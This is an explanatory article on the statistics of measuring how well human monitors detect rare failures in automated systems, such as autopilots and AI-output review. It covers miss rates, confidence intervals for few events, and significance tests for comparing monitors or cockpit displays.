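# Measuring how well people detect rare failures in automated systems

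## What a detection rate is and what it takes to measure one

Many automated systems are supervised by a person whose job is to notice when they fail. Pilots watch autopilots, air traffic controllers watch software that predicts collisions, and drivers watch the partial automation that steers their cars. Radiologists, baggage screeners and reviewers of AI output often go through images or decisions that a machine has already processed and look for the ones it got wrong. A person in any of these roles is a *monitor*, and a failure or hazard that the monitor should notice and act on is a *critical event*. The *detection rate* is the share of critical events that the monitor catches, and the *miss rate* is the share that the monitor misses.

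In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second and report the rare double steps. These came 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch.

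Automation has since put many more people in the radar operator's position, in cockpits, nuclear power plants, factories and hospital wards. They have to notice a failure before they can do anything about it. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research, describes an operator who has learned to rely on the system and must suddenly detect that it has failed, then recover, sometimes with very little time. When the person monitoring the system is the last check, the number of failures that get through is the number that occur multiplied by the miss rate, so halving the miss rate prevents as many of them as halving the machine's failure rate.

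Nobody can safely assume that the miss rate is low. In one set of experiments that Gawron summarises, people who ran an engine-status task by hand detected 70% of the engine malfunctions, while people who watched automation do it detected fewer than 40%. But when 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility, the only failures they missed were in the axis they were flying by hand. Gawron calls the research sparse and contradictory. It seems likely that the miss rate depends on the task, so it has to be measured.

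### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 automated decisions, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches 7 of the wrong ones, misses 3, and never flags a correct one. Every decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is wrong and whether the reviewer flags it.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
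| Decision is wrong | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Decision is sound | 0 false alarms | 9,990 correct rejections | 9,990 |
| Total | 7 | 9,993 | 10,000 |

The monitor caught 7 of the 10 wrong decisions, so its detection rate is 70% and its miss rate is 30%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the monitor wrongly flags, here 0 out of 9,990. The *event frequency*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are critical events, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

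Detections are easy to count when people make a separate decision about each case. A pilot watching an autopilot is instead monitoring for failures that may happen at any time, so an experimenter has to decide how late a response can come and still count as a detection. Gawron reports a simulator study of 24 pilots in which first responses to a runaway roll came within 5 seconds, while responses to a slowly drifting attitude indicator took 12.7 to 263 seconds. With a one-minute limit, all of the roll responses would count as detections, but the slowest drift responses would count as misses. Continuous watching also provides no natural count of correct rejections, so such studies usually report false alarms and event frequency per hour.

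### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that the reviewer judged correctly, barely distinguishes a reviewer who catches most failures from one who catches none. With 7 hits and 9,990 correct rejections out of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer's accuracy is 99.97%. A reviewer who never flags anything, perhaps because he has stopped looking, misses all 10 wrong decisions and still scores 99.9%.

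A third reviewer catches all 10 wrong decisions and wrongly flags 10 sound ones. Her accuracy is 99.9%, the same as that of the reviewer who has stopped looking, but she is the best of the three in any job where missing a failure does more harm than rechecking a sound decision. When critical events are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of correct rejections, which a monitor can make without checking anything.

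Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884, when a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps named Finley published results for his experimental tornado forecasts. The forecasts were generally more than 95% correct, and the claim drew immediate attention, according to the meteorologist Allan Murphy's history of the affair. Nearly all of the correct forecasts were for places and days without a tornado. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, gives one standard score by which the same forecasts were 36% better than chance. Finley did have some skill, but the percentage he published was a poor measure of it.

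### How many flags are right

The reviewer in the example raised no false alarms, which is a generous assumption. If the reviewer had wrongly flagged just 1% of the 9,990 sound decisions, that would have added about 100 false alarms. Only 7 of the roughly 107 flags would then have been right, or about one in fifteen.

The false alarm rate and the share of flags that are wrong are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. They divide by different things. The false alarm rate divides by the sound cases, of which there are thousands; the other figure divides by the flags, of which there are few. If *p* is the event frequency, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

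share of flags that are right = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

With the detection rate fixed at 70% and the false alarm rate at 1%, the event frequency alone makes the difference between flags that are nearly always right and flags that are nearly always wrong:

| Event frequency | Hits per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
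| 50% | 3,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 700 | 90 | 89% |
| 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 7% |

At the lowest frequency, half of the flags would be right only if the reviewer raised no more than 7 false alarms in 9,990 sound decisions, about one in 1,400.

The same arithmetic applies when software alerts a human monitor. In 2007 Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display with an imperfect collision alert. In their second experiment the basic alert was set to catch 36 of 40 conflicts and to go off wrongly for 16 of 40 harmless aircraft, so about 70% of its alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe warn that where hazards are very rare, the share of true alerts may fall well below 50%. If one aircraft in a hundred were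 on a conflict course, about 2% of the same system's alerts would be true. People who receive mostly false alerts may begin to respond late or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the alerts that network security analysts sift are already false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

### Sensitivity and criterion

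A monitor can raise the detection rate just by flagging more cases, without getting better at telling which ones are wrong. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s as Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to flag them. Each case gives the monitor some evidence that something is wrong. Wrong cases give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some sound cases look worse than some wrong ones. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread around them, and it describes how well the monitor can tell critical events from sound cases. (Medical writers use the same word for the detection rate.) The *criterion* is how much evidence the monitor requires before reporting an event. A detection rate can drop because sensitivity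 fell or because the criterion became stricter. False alarms help to show which, since they increase when sensitivity falls and decrease when the criterion becomes stricter. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this check fails when false alarms are already at or near zero, because they have no room to fall. This is the case for the reviewer in the example, so the four counts can't show whether the 3 missed decisions looked sound or the reviewer had doubts and let them pass.

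### What a measurement needs

A reliable detection rate requires enough critical events, events as rare and varied as the real ones, and knowledge of which cases were truly wrong. Each requirement is attainable, but meeting all three together is hard because most ways of meeting one compromise another.

The need for many events conflicts most directly with the need for them to be rare. If the reviewer spends a minute on each decision, 10,000 decisions take about four working weeks and yield 10 critical events, and a miss rate estimated from 10 events is very uncertain. Some automation fails too rarely for waiting to be practical. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone watching one of them day and night would wait more than 1,100 years on average for a failure.

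So experimenters make failures common. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022) had 28 people watch four rotating patterns for half an hour and report when one fell out of step. They used six targets a minute, 180 in all, and said they did so to get enough data. If failures were as rare as they are for the reviewer, and each decision took a minute, it would take 3,000 hours to present 180 of them, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Wickens and Colcombe added a new aircraft to the display every 10 seconds and made about half of them conflicts, and they acknowledge that conflicts are far rarer in real airspace.

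The National Research Council chapter reports that people detect signals more accurately when the signals come more often. A detection rate from a test full of failures is therefore probably too high for a job where failures hardly ever happen. The problem gets harder as automation improves, because a very reliable system produces few failures to learn from and may also make its supervisor less likely to notice one. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, calls this second difficulty the automation conundrum.

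The variety of failures in a study matters because the detection rate depends on the mixture. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots on final approach faced different kinds of autopilot failure. When the autopilot went dead, they missed 39 of 216 failures, or 18%. When it drifted off at a quarter of a degree per second, they missed 5 of 216, or 2%. Pooling the two gives a miss rate of 10%, which describes neither kind, and a different mixture could have produced any figure between 2% and 18%. To get the right figure for real flying, an experimenter needs to know how often each kind of failure occurs there, which is poorly known for rare failures. Covering more kinds also leaves fewer events of each, so ten critical events split evenly among five kinds provide only two of each.

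Measuring a detection rate also requires knowing which cases were wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter created the failures and has a complete list of them. In real operation, failures occur at their true frequency and in their true mixture, but nobody has such a list. The reviewer's record would contain 7 correct flags and 9,993 decisions passed as sound, and it would look the same if the reviewer had missed 70 wrong decisions instead of 3. The detection rate would then be 9%, and nobody could find that out without rechecking decisions the reviewer had passed.

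## How uncertain a miss rate is when events are few

Suppose someone rechecks all 9,993 decisions that the reviewer passed and confirms that exactly 3 were wrong. The reviewer therefore missed 3 of the 10 critical events. The miss rate is still uncertain, because an employer wants to know what share of failures this reviewer misses in general, including future ones, and 10 failures are a small sample for estimating that.

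### Only the critical events count

The usual model treats each critical event like the toss of a biased coin. The monitor misses it with a fixed probability *p*, the true miss rate, and the outcome of one event has no effect on the next. The number of misses in *n* events then follows a binomial distribution:

probability of exactly *k* misses = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* events the monitor misses.

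A reviewer who has a true miss rate of 30% and sees 10 wrong decisions every month will miss exactly 3 of them in only 27% of months. He will miss one or none in 15% of months, and five or more in another 15%. So in about 30% of months, his observed miss rate will be either 10% or lower, or 50% or higher, even though his true rate hasn't changed. A reviewer who truly misses half of all failures also has a 12% chance of missing exactly 3 in 10, which would make the two reviewers look equally good.

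The typical distance between the observed and the true miss rate is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true miss rate and *n* is the number of failures. With a true rate of 30% and 10 failures, it is about 14 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many failures. Only failures count toward *n*, so 200 hours with an autopilot that fails twice give an *n* of 2. If two monitors each meet 10 failures, one in 100 cases and the other in 10,000, their records give equally precise estimates of their miss rates, though the rarity of failures may change how well people watch.

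The reviewer judged 9,990 sound cases without a false alarm, which puts the false alarm rate under about 0.03%, by a rule derived below. The same month of work narrows the miss rate only to between about 7% and 65%. The interval for accuracy is also narrow, 99.91% to 99.99%, but that doesn't help, because accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

### Which interval to use

The range of 7% to 65% is a 95% confidence interval. If the method used to calculate it were applied to many studies, at least 95% of the resulting ranges would include the true value. There are several methods for calculating a confidence interval, and they give different ranges when there are few events.

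The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 misses in 10 it runs from 2% to 58%. For no misses in 10 it runs from 0% to 0%, even though 10 catches don't prove that the monitor never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same problem in tests of language models, where a model may get every question in a small set right. A larger sample doesn't always make the interval reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval includes a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592, a sudden drop that occurs because the number of misses must be a whole number.

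The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed outcomes, is no better here, because if all 10 outcomes are catches, every resample also contains 10 catches. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals from 15 yes-or-no outcomes included the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

Three recipes are worth considering instead.

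The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial formula directly. For 3 misses in 10 failures, the lower limit of the 95% interval is 6.7%, the miss rate at which 3 or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is 65.2%, the rate at which 3 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%.

The Wilson interval keeps every candidate value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it computes the standard error from the candidate and not from the observed rate. That is why it doesn't collapse at zero. With *z* = 1.96 and an observed rate *r* = *k*/*n*, its limits are

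(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)) × √(*r*(1 − *r*) + *z*²/(4*n*)).

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for the miss rate, which is meant to express ignorance. Adding the reviewer's misses to the first number and catches to the second gives Beta(3.5, 7.5), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Misses | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys | Wald |
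|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% | 0–22% | 0–0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% | 9–61% | 2–58% |
| 30 of 100 | 21–40% | 22–40% | 22–39% | 21–39% |

Wilson is the sensible default for reporting a miss rate with a two-sided interval. Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer, and Wilson's formula is easy to put in a spreadsheet. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its intervals often include the true value much more than 95% of the time and are wider than necessary. However, Clopper-Pearson guarantees that coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. That guarantee justifies the wider interval when someone has to certify that a miss rate is below a ceiling and an error would be dangerous.

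Jeffreys limits are most useful for one-sided statements, such as "the miss rate is at most so much", when the monitor has missed at least one event. According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), the coverage of one-sided Jeffreys limits stays steady as the true rate changes, while that of Wilson limits drifts. When the monitor has missed nothing, however, the Jeffreys upper limit seems too low to trust. For no misses in 10 events the limit is 22%, but a monitor with that true miss rate would still have a clean record 8% of the time, rather than the 2.5% the limit implies.

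Brown and colleagues themselves suggest replacing that one limit with 31%, the Clopper-Pearson value. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found a more general weakness. When no events have been observed, priors meant to express ignorance give very different answers. After 10 trials without an event, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 24%, while other supposedly neutral priors can put it arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on real knowledge.

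With 100 events, the methods for calculating an interval for the miss rate give limits that differ by about one percentage point. With 10 events, the choice of method moves a limit by several percentage points, but every method gives a wide interval.

### When the monitor misses nothing

A clean record is the result that everyone hopes for and the easiest to overrate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of catching all *n* events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with one is the *p* at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

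(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 10 events the bound is 26%. (The 31% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) The bound can be approximated without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Winkler and colleagues trace to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. It slightly overestimates the bound in small samples, giving 30% instead of 26% at 10 events and 15% instead of 14% at 20 events.

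Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

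A tester can also solve the same equation for the number of events a monitor must catch to demonstrate a low miss rate. The case counts and times below assume one critical event per 1,000 cases and one minute per case, as in the running example.

| To show a miss rate below | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss | Cases needed with no misses | Full-time reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
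| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 | 12 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 | 6 months |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 | 2½ years |

Even good monitors will often fail these tests. Someone whose true miss rate is 5%, half the 10% ceiling, has only a 23% chance of catching 29 events in a row. In the other two rows, a monitor at half the ceiling also passes less than a quarter of the time. A tester who wants good monitors to pass has to allow some misses and plan for more events.

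The tester also has to choose the row and column in advance. Suppose the plan was 29 events, but the monitor misses one and the tester continues to 46, hoping for no more misses. This gives the monitor a second chance to pass, so a monitor who truly misses 10% of events will pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a proposed and so far untested procedure for authorising AI systems. It would credit a safeguard, such as human review, only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of errors would take at least 299 realistic errors, and very few organisations could wait for that many to occur.

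Treating an upper bound as an estimate overstates the likely miss rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 0.4/*n* as a best estimate after no misses in *n* events. For 10 events that is 4%, far below the upper bound of 26%. Both figures are legitimate, the 4% as an estimate of the likely miss rate and the 26% as a limit on how high it could plausibly be.

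Winkler and colleagues describe a case where the choice between a bound and an estimate mattered. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's bound as the test's false alarm rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using a rate of zero gave 100%, and using their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The bound, though meant to be cautious, understated the probability of the disorder. Someone forecasting how many failures a monitor will miss next year should likewise use an estimate and its whole range, and keep the bound for worst-case planning.

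### How many events an estimate takes

Sometimes the aim is to estimate the miss rate and not to show that it is low. For an interval of plus or minus *d*, the Wald formula gives an adequate planning figure once the numbers are in the hundreds:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

Estimating a miss rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes 323 critical events, or about 323,000 cases at one event per 1,000 cases. Estimating it to within 10 points takes 81 events, and to within 2 points takes more than 2,000. The tester has to guess the miss rate beforehand. A guess of 50% requires the most events, 385 instead of 323 for a margin of 5 points.

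Medical researchers plan studies of diagnostic tests in the same two steps. They work out how many people with the disease they need, then divide by the prevalence. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, gives 264 as the number of deficient people needed for one combination of expected detection rate and precision. Finding them means testing 1,320 people where 20% of the population has the deficiency, and 2,640 where 10% does. Both prevalences are fairly high by medical standards, and they are 200 and 100 times the reviewer's event frequency.

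A margin of 5 points is also of little use when the miss rate is low. An estimate of "2%, give or take 5 points" doesn't distinguish an excellent monitor from a mediocre one. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the size of the proportion. Achieving the same relative margin takes more failures when the monitor is better. A margin of 5 points is one sixth of a 30% miss rate, and estimating a 2% miss rate to within one sixth takes almost 6,800 failures.

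### Nobody controls how many failures occur

So far the number of critical events has been fixed, but in real operation it varies by chance. If failures occur independently and average 10 a month, about 97% of months will have between 4 and 17. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate is 1% to 81% in a month with 4 events and 1 miss, and 10% to 56% in a month with 17 events and 5 misses.

*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) finds that the standard Wilson interval still performs well when the number of trials, here the number of events, is itself random. But this randomness makes it harder to choose the size of a study. A study of 299,000 cases will contain 299 events on average, so it has roughly an even chance of falling short. To be 95% sure of meeting 299 events, the tester needs about 328,000 cases. For 29 events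 the margin is proportionally larger, about 38,000 cases instead of 29,000. A shift in which nothing fails provides no information about the miss rate, however attentive the monitor was.

### Ten events seen by one person

The binomial model assumes that the outcomes are independent, and in most studies they aren't. If 20 people each watch for 10 events, the study has 200 outcomes, but careless participants will miss many of their 10 and careful ones will miss hardly any. Once we know how someone did on the first few events, we learn less from the rest.

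Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of events per person and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two events seen by the same person. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 200 events give about as much information as 71 independent ones. If the miss rate is 30%, the margin of error grows from about 6 points to nearly 11.

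With an average miss rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.2 means that individual miss rates have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so some people miss hardly anything and others miss half. The result depends heavily on the correlation, which testers rarely know in advance. The 200 events would be equivalent to 138 independent ones if *ρ* were 0.05, and to only 36 if it were 0.5.

Each additional event per person adds less information. At *ρ* = 0.2, 20 people with 50 events each provide 1,000 outcomes, which carry as much information as about 93 independent ones. Showing those 20 people more events could never raise that figure above 100. Two hundred people with one event each would provide 200 independent outcomes. If the budget allows, recruiting more people is better than lengthening the session.

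This correction is needed when the miss rate is meant to describe reviewers in general. The reviewer's interval of 7% to 65% describes only him. With a correlation of 0.2, his 10 events give less information about reviewers in general than 4 independent events would, and one person's results aren't enough to estimate the correlation.

Correlation can also come from the events themselves. If a single software bug produced all 10 wrong decisions and they look alike, a reviewer who recognises one will probably recognise the rest, so the 10 events count as little more than one. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests that ask a language model several questions about each passage. One standard remedy is to compute the standard error from the clusters in the data. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were still unreliable when there were few data, and they favour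 Bayesian models that represent the clusters explicitly.

### Averages over unlike failures

A miss rate can have a narrow interval and still describe no failure that anyone will meet. In the 1968 autopilot study that Gawron summarises, the pooled miss rate of 10% has a Wilson interval of 8% to 13%, which includes neither the 18% for dead autopilots nor the 2% for slow drifts. More data of the same kind would only tighten the interval around the pooled figure. (The interval treats the failures as independent, which they weren't if the same pilots met several.)

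A monitor who catches every failure in a test may still have a blind spot for one kind of failure. Suppose he always misses a kind that makes up 3% of all failures, perhaps because the display doesn't show it, and catches everything else. There is a 17% chance that 59 events will include none of this kind, in which case he passes the test for a miss rate below 5%. That claim is true, since his overall miss rate is 3%, but it becomes false if a software update makes this kind 5% or more of all failures. If this is also the kind that kills people, the overall miss rate is the wrong figure to certify even before the update.

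The remedy is to count each kind of failure separately, as Bowyer and colleagues advise for benchmarks made up of unlike sub-tasks. *Rectal swabs vs bulk faeces PCR testing*, the protocol for a trial of a diagnostic method, does the same, requiring at least 73 positive samples for each important group of pathogens. For a monitor facing five kinds of failure, showing a miss rate below 10% for each would take 29 events per kind with no misses, or 145 in all. Each of the five bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so keeping the chance that any of them is wrong to 5% raises the requirement to 44 events per kind.

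If the five kinds of failure are equally common and one case in 1,000 is a failure, it takes about 145,000 cases to collect 29 failures of each kind, or 145 in total. But the kinds are seldom equally common. A kind that accounts for one failure in a hundred occurs once in 100,000 cases, so collecting 29 of them would take 2.9 million cases, or about 24 years of full-time reviewing.

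## Testing whether one monitor or display does better than another

People usually measure a miss rate to choose between two reviewers, displays or procedures. Comparing two miss rates takes more critical events than estimating one, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose one reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and misses 3 of the 10. A second reviewer checks a fresh batch with the same numbers and misses none. An employer might well prefer the second reviewer because of a gap that two equally good reviewers could easily produce by chance.

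A significance test assumes that the two monitors or displays have the same true miss rate and calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

### Separate events for each monitor

The chi-square test divides the observed difference by its standard error:

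*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √(*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the observed miss rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of events, and *r* the miss rate with both sets pooled. The square of *z* is the chi-square statistic. For 3 of 10 against 0 of 10, *z* is 1.88 and p is 0.06. But the test relies on a bell-curve approximation, and a common rule of thumb asks for at least 5 expected misses and 5 expected catches on each side. Here the expected number of misses is 1.5 per reviewer.

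Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It holds the total number of misses fixed and counts the ways they could be distributed among the events. Three misses can be distributed among 20 events in 1,140 ways. The first reviewer gets all three in 120 of these, and the second does in another 120, so p is 240/1,140, or 0.21. For a significant difference, one reviewer would have to miss at least 5 of 10 events if the other missed none, or at least 9 if the other missed 3.

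With very few events, no result can reach significance at the 0.05 level on Fisher's test. If one monitor misses all 3 of its events and another misses none of 3, there are 20 ways to place the three misses among the six events, and 2 of them are this extreme, so p is 0.10. With 4 events each and the same pattern, p is 2/70, or 0.029. The chi-square test is an approximation, and for these two results it gives p-values of 0.014 and 0.005, which are far too low.

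Fisher's test is strict partly because it compares the result only with outcomes that have the same total number of misses. Barnard's test drops that restriction and uses the shared miss rate that makes the observed split most probable. For 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, that rate is 50%, and the probability of such a split in either direction is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031. A tester can therefore get a significant result from six events, but only if one monitor misses all three of its events and the other misses none. The tester also has to choose Barnard's test before seeing the data, because choosing it afterward raises the chance of a false positive.

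Comparing two confidence intervals by eye does not replace a statistical test. If one monitor misses 30 of 100 events and another misses 17 of 100, the Wilson intervals are 22% to 40% and 11% to 26%. The intervals overlap, but a chi-square test gives p = 0.03.

### The same events for both monitors

Suppose instead that the second reviewer checks the same 10,000 decisions as the first. McNemar's test then uses only the discordant pairs, the events that one reviewer caught and the other missed, because the other events don't show which reviewer is better. If the reviewers are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, so when all *n* pairs favour the same reviewer, p is 2 × 0.5ⁿ. Five pairs give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so at least six are needed for p to fall below 0.05. A common approximate version of the test gives p = 0.046 with only four pairs, where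 the exact value is 0.125.

The first reviewer missed only 3 of the 10 wrong decisions, so even a second reviewer who catches all 10 gets p = 0.25. If the first reviewer's true miss rate is 30% and the second's is zero, both need to review the same 25 or so critical events for an 80% chance of at least six discordant ones, meaning events that only one of them catches.

When real failures are scarce, having two reviewers check the same events reduces the number of events needed to compare them. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of failures and the other misses 15%. If they check separate events, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires 242 events in total, as the formula below shows. If they check the same events, it requires about 124 when their misses are unrelated, and only about 52 when the better reviewer misses nothing that the other catches.

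A surprise failure is less useful for comparing two displays with the same person, because the first failure alerts them to the possibility of a second. *Test Scenarios for Rare Events* (Newman and Foyle, 2003) describes an experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price in which each pilot twice found an aeroplane on the runway during a simulated landing, once with each type of display. Pilots reacted faster the second time. Starting half the participants with each display stops the order from favouring either one, but half the data still come from people who have been alerted by the first event.

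### Several events per person

Most experiments show each participant several events, and the outcomes are then correlated. A mixed logistic model handles this by giving each person, and if necessary each event, its own tendency towards a miss:

log(odds of a miss) = *a* + *b* × display + *u*(person) + *v*(event).

The odds are the miss rate divided by the detection rate. The display variable is 0 for one display and 1 for the other, so *b* is the effect of interest. The model treats the *u* and *v* terms as draws from bell curves and estimates how wide those curves are. If some people cope with the new display much better than others, the model also needs a term that lets *b* vary between people. Without it, the p-value will be too small.

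This is the right model for a large experiment, but it is unreliable with few events. When one condition has no misses, the best-fitting *b* is infinite. Software typically stops at a very large value with an enormous standard error and reports a p-value near 1. Even without the *u* and *v* terms, comparing 3 of 10 with 0 of 10 gives a p-value near 1 by that method, 0.03 by the likelihood-ratio test, which is also standard, and 0.21 by Fisher's test. Such a large difference in p-values suggests that the data can't settle the question.

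Having few participants causes a different problem. The model may estimate the spread between people as zero, and it then treats every event as independent. A Bayesian version with mild prior assumptions about *b* and the spread avoids both failures, though the result then depends partly on those assumptions. A simpler analysis, which is often enough, calculates each person's miss rate with each display, takes the difference, and tests whether the differences average zero. The sample size is then the number of people, which is the right figure if the conclusion is about people in general.

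### How many events a comparison takes

The probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size is its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For separate events, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = [1.96√(2*r*(1 − *r*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true miss rates and *r* is their average. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% power.

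| Miss rate falls from | to | Independent critical events per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 36 |
| 30% | 15% | 121 |
| 30% | 20% | 294 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,251 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |

Halving the miss rate is a big improvement in practice, but detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes 121 events per condition, or about 134 with Fisher's test. At one event per 1,000 cases and a minute per case, 121 events take nearly a year of full-time reviewing in each condition. With 10 events per condition, Fisher's test would detect this halving only about 3% of the time, so a study that small isn't worth running.

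Halving the miss rate is harder to show for a better monitor. Showing a drop from 2% to 1% takes about 19 times as many events as showing a drop from 30% to 15%, because there are so few misses to compare. All the figures assume independent events, so they must be multiplied by the design effect if each person sees several events in a single condition.

### Hofer's cockpit displays

A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the windscreen, so a pilot can read it while looking outside. Head-down displays are the ordinary instruments on the panel. Newman and Foyle describe an experiment from 2000 in which Hofer and three colleagues had 12 pilots fly instrument take-offs and approaches. Each pilot encountered 16 events, for a total of 192. Some were on the display, such as a frozen airspeed reading, some were in the outside scene, such as an aircraft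 on the runway, and some were in both. The pilots missed 36% of the events with the head-up display and 26% with the head-down display.

Testing whether the head-up display is worse requires the number of events with each display. Newman and Foyle give only the total, so we assume an equal split of 96 and 96. The percentages then correspond to 35 misses with the head-up display and 25 with the other. The chi-square test gives *z* = 1.56 and p = 0.12, and Fisher's test gives p of about 0.16. The miss rate is 10 points higher with the head-up display, with a 95% interval from 3 points lower to 23 points higher.

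That calculation treats the 192 events as independent, but they came from 12 pilots. The effect of correlation between a pilot's outcomes depends on which pilots used which display. Suppose six pilots used only the head-up display and six only the head-down one, and that two outcomes from the same pilot have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 4, so the 96 events per display carry as much information as 24 independent ones. The p-value rises to 0.44 and the interval widens to between −16 and +36 points. One careless pilot in the head-up group could account for much of the difference between the displays.

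If every pilot flew eight events with each display, the same correlation makes the comparison more precise. A careless pilot misses more events with both displays, and this cancels out when the test compares them. The standard error shrinks by about a tenth and p falls to 0.08, or 0.11 after adjusting for the small number of pilots. This assumes that the displays affect all pilots equally. If they don't, the standard error grows again. Correcting for correlation therefore doesn't always weaken a result, and the p-value here could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.44.

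The study was too small to compare the displays reliably. If the true rates were 36% and 26%, a test with 96 independent events per display would have about 32% power, and reaching 80% would take 335 events per display. Newman and Foyle note that only 72 of the 192 events were serious enough to count as hazards. Testing only those, again split equally between the displays, would reduce the power to about 15%. But 16 events per pilot is already a lot, and Newman and Foyle warn that testers must weigh statistical significance against the realism lost by including an artificial number of "rare" events.

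### When the difference is not significant

The interval includes zero, but it also includes a miss rate 20 points higher with the head-up display, so p = 0.12 does not show that the two displays are equally safe. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but when there are few events, they are also compatible with a wide range of differences.

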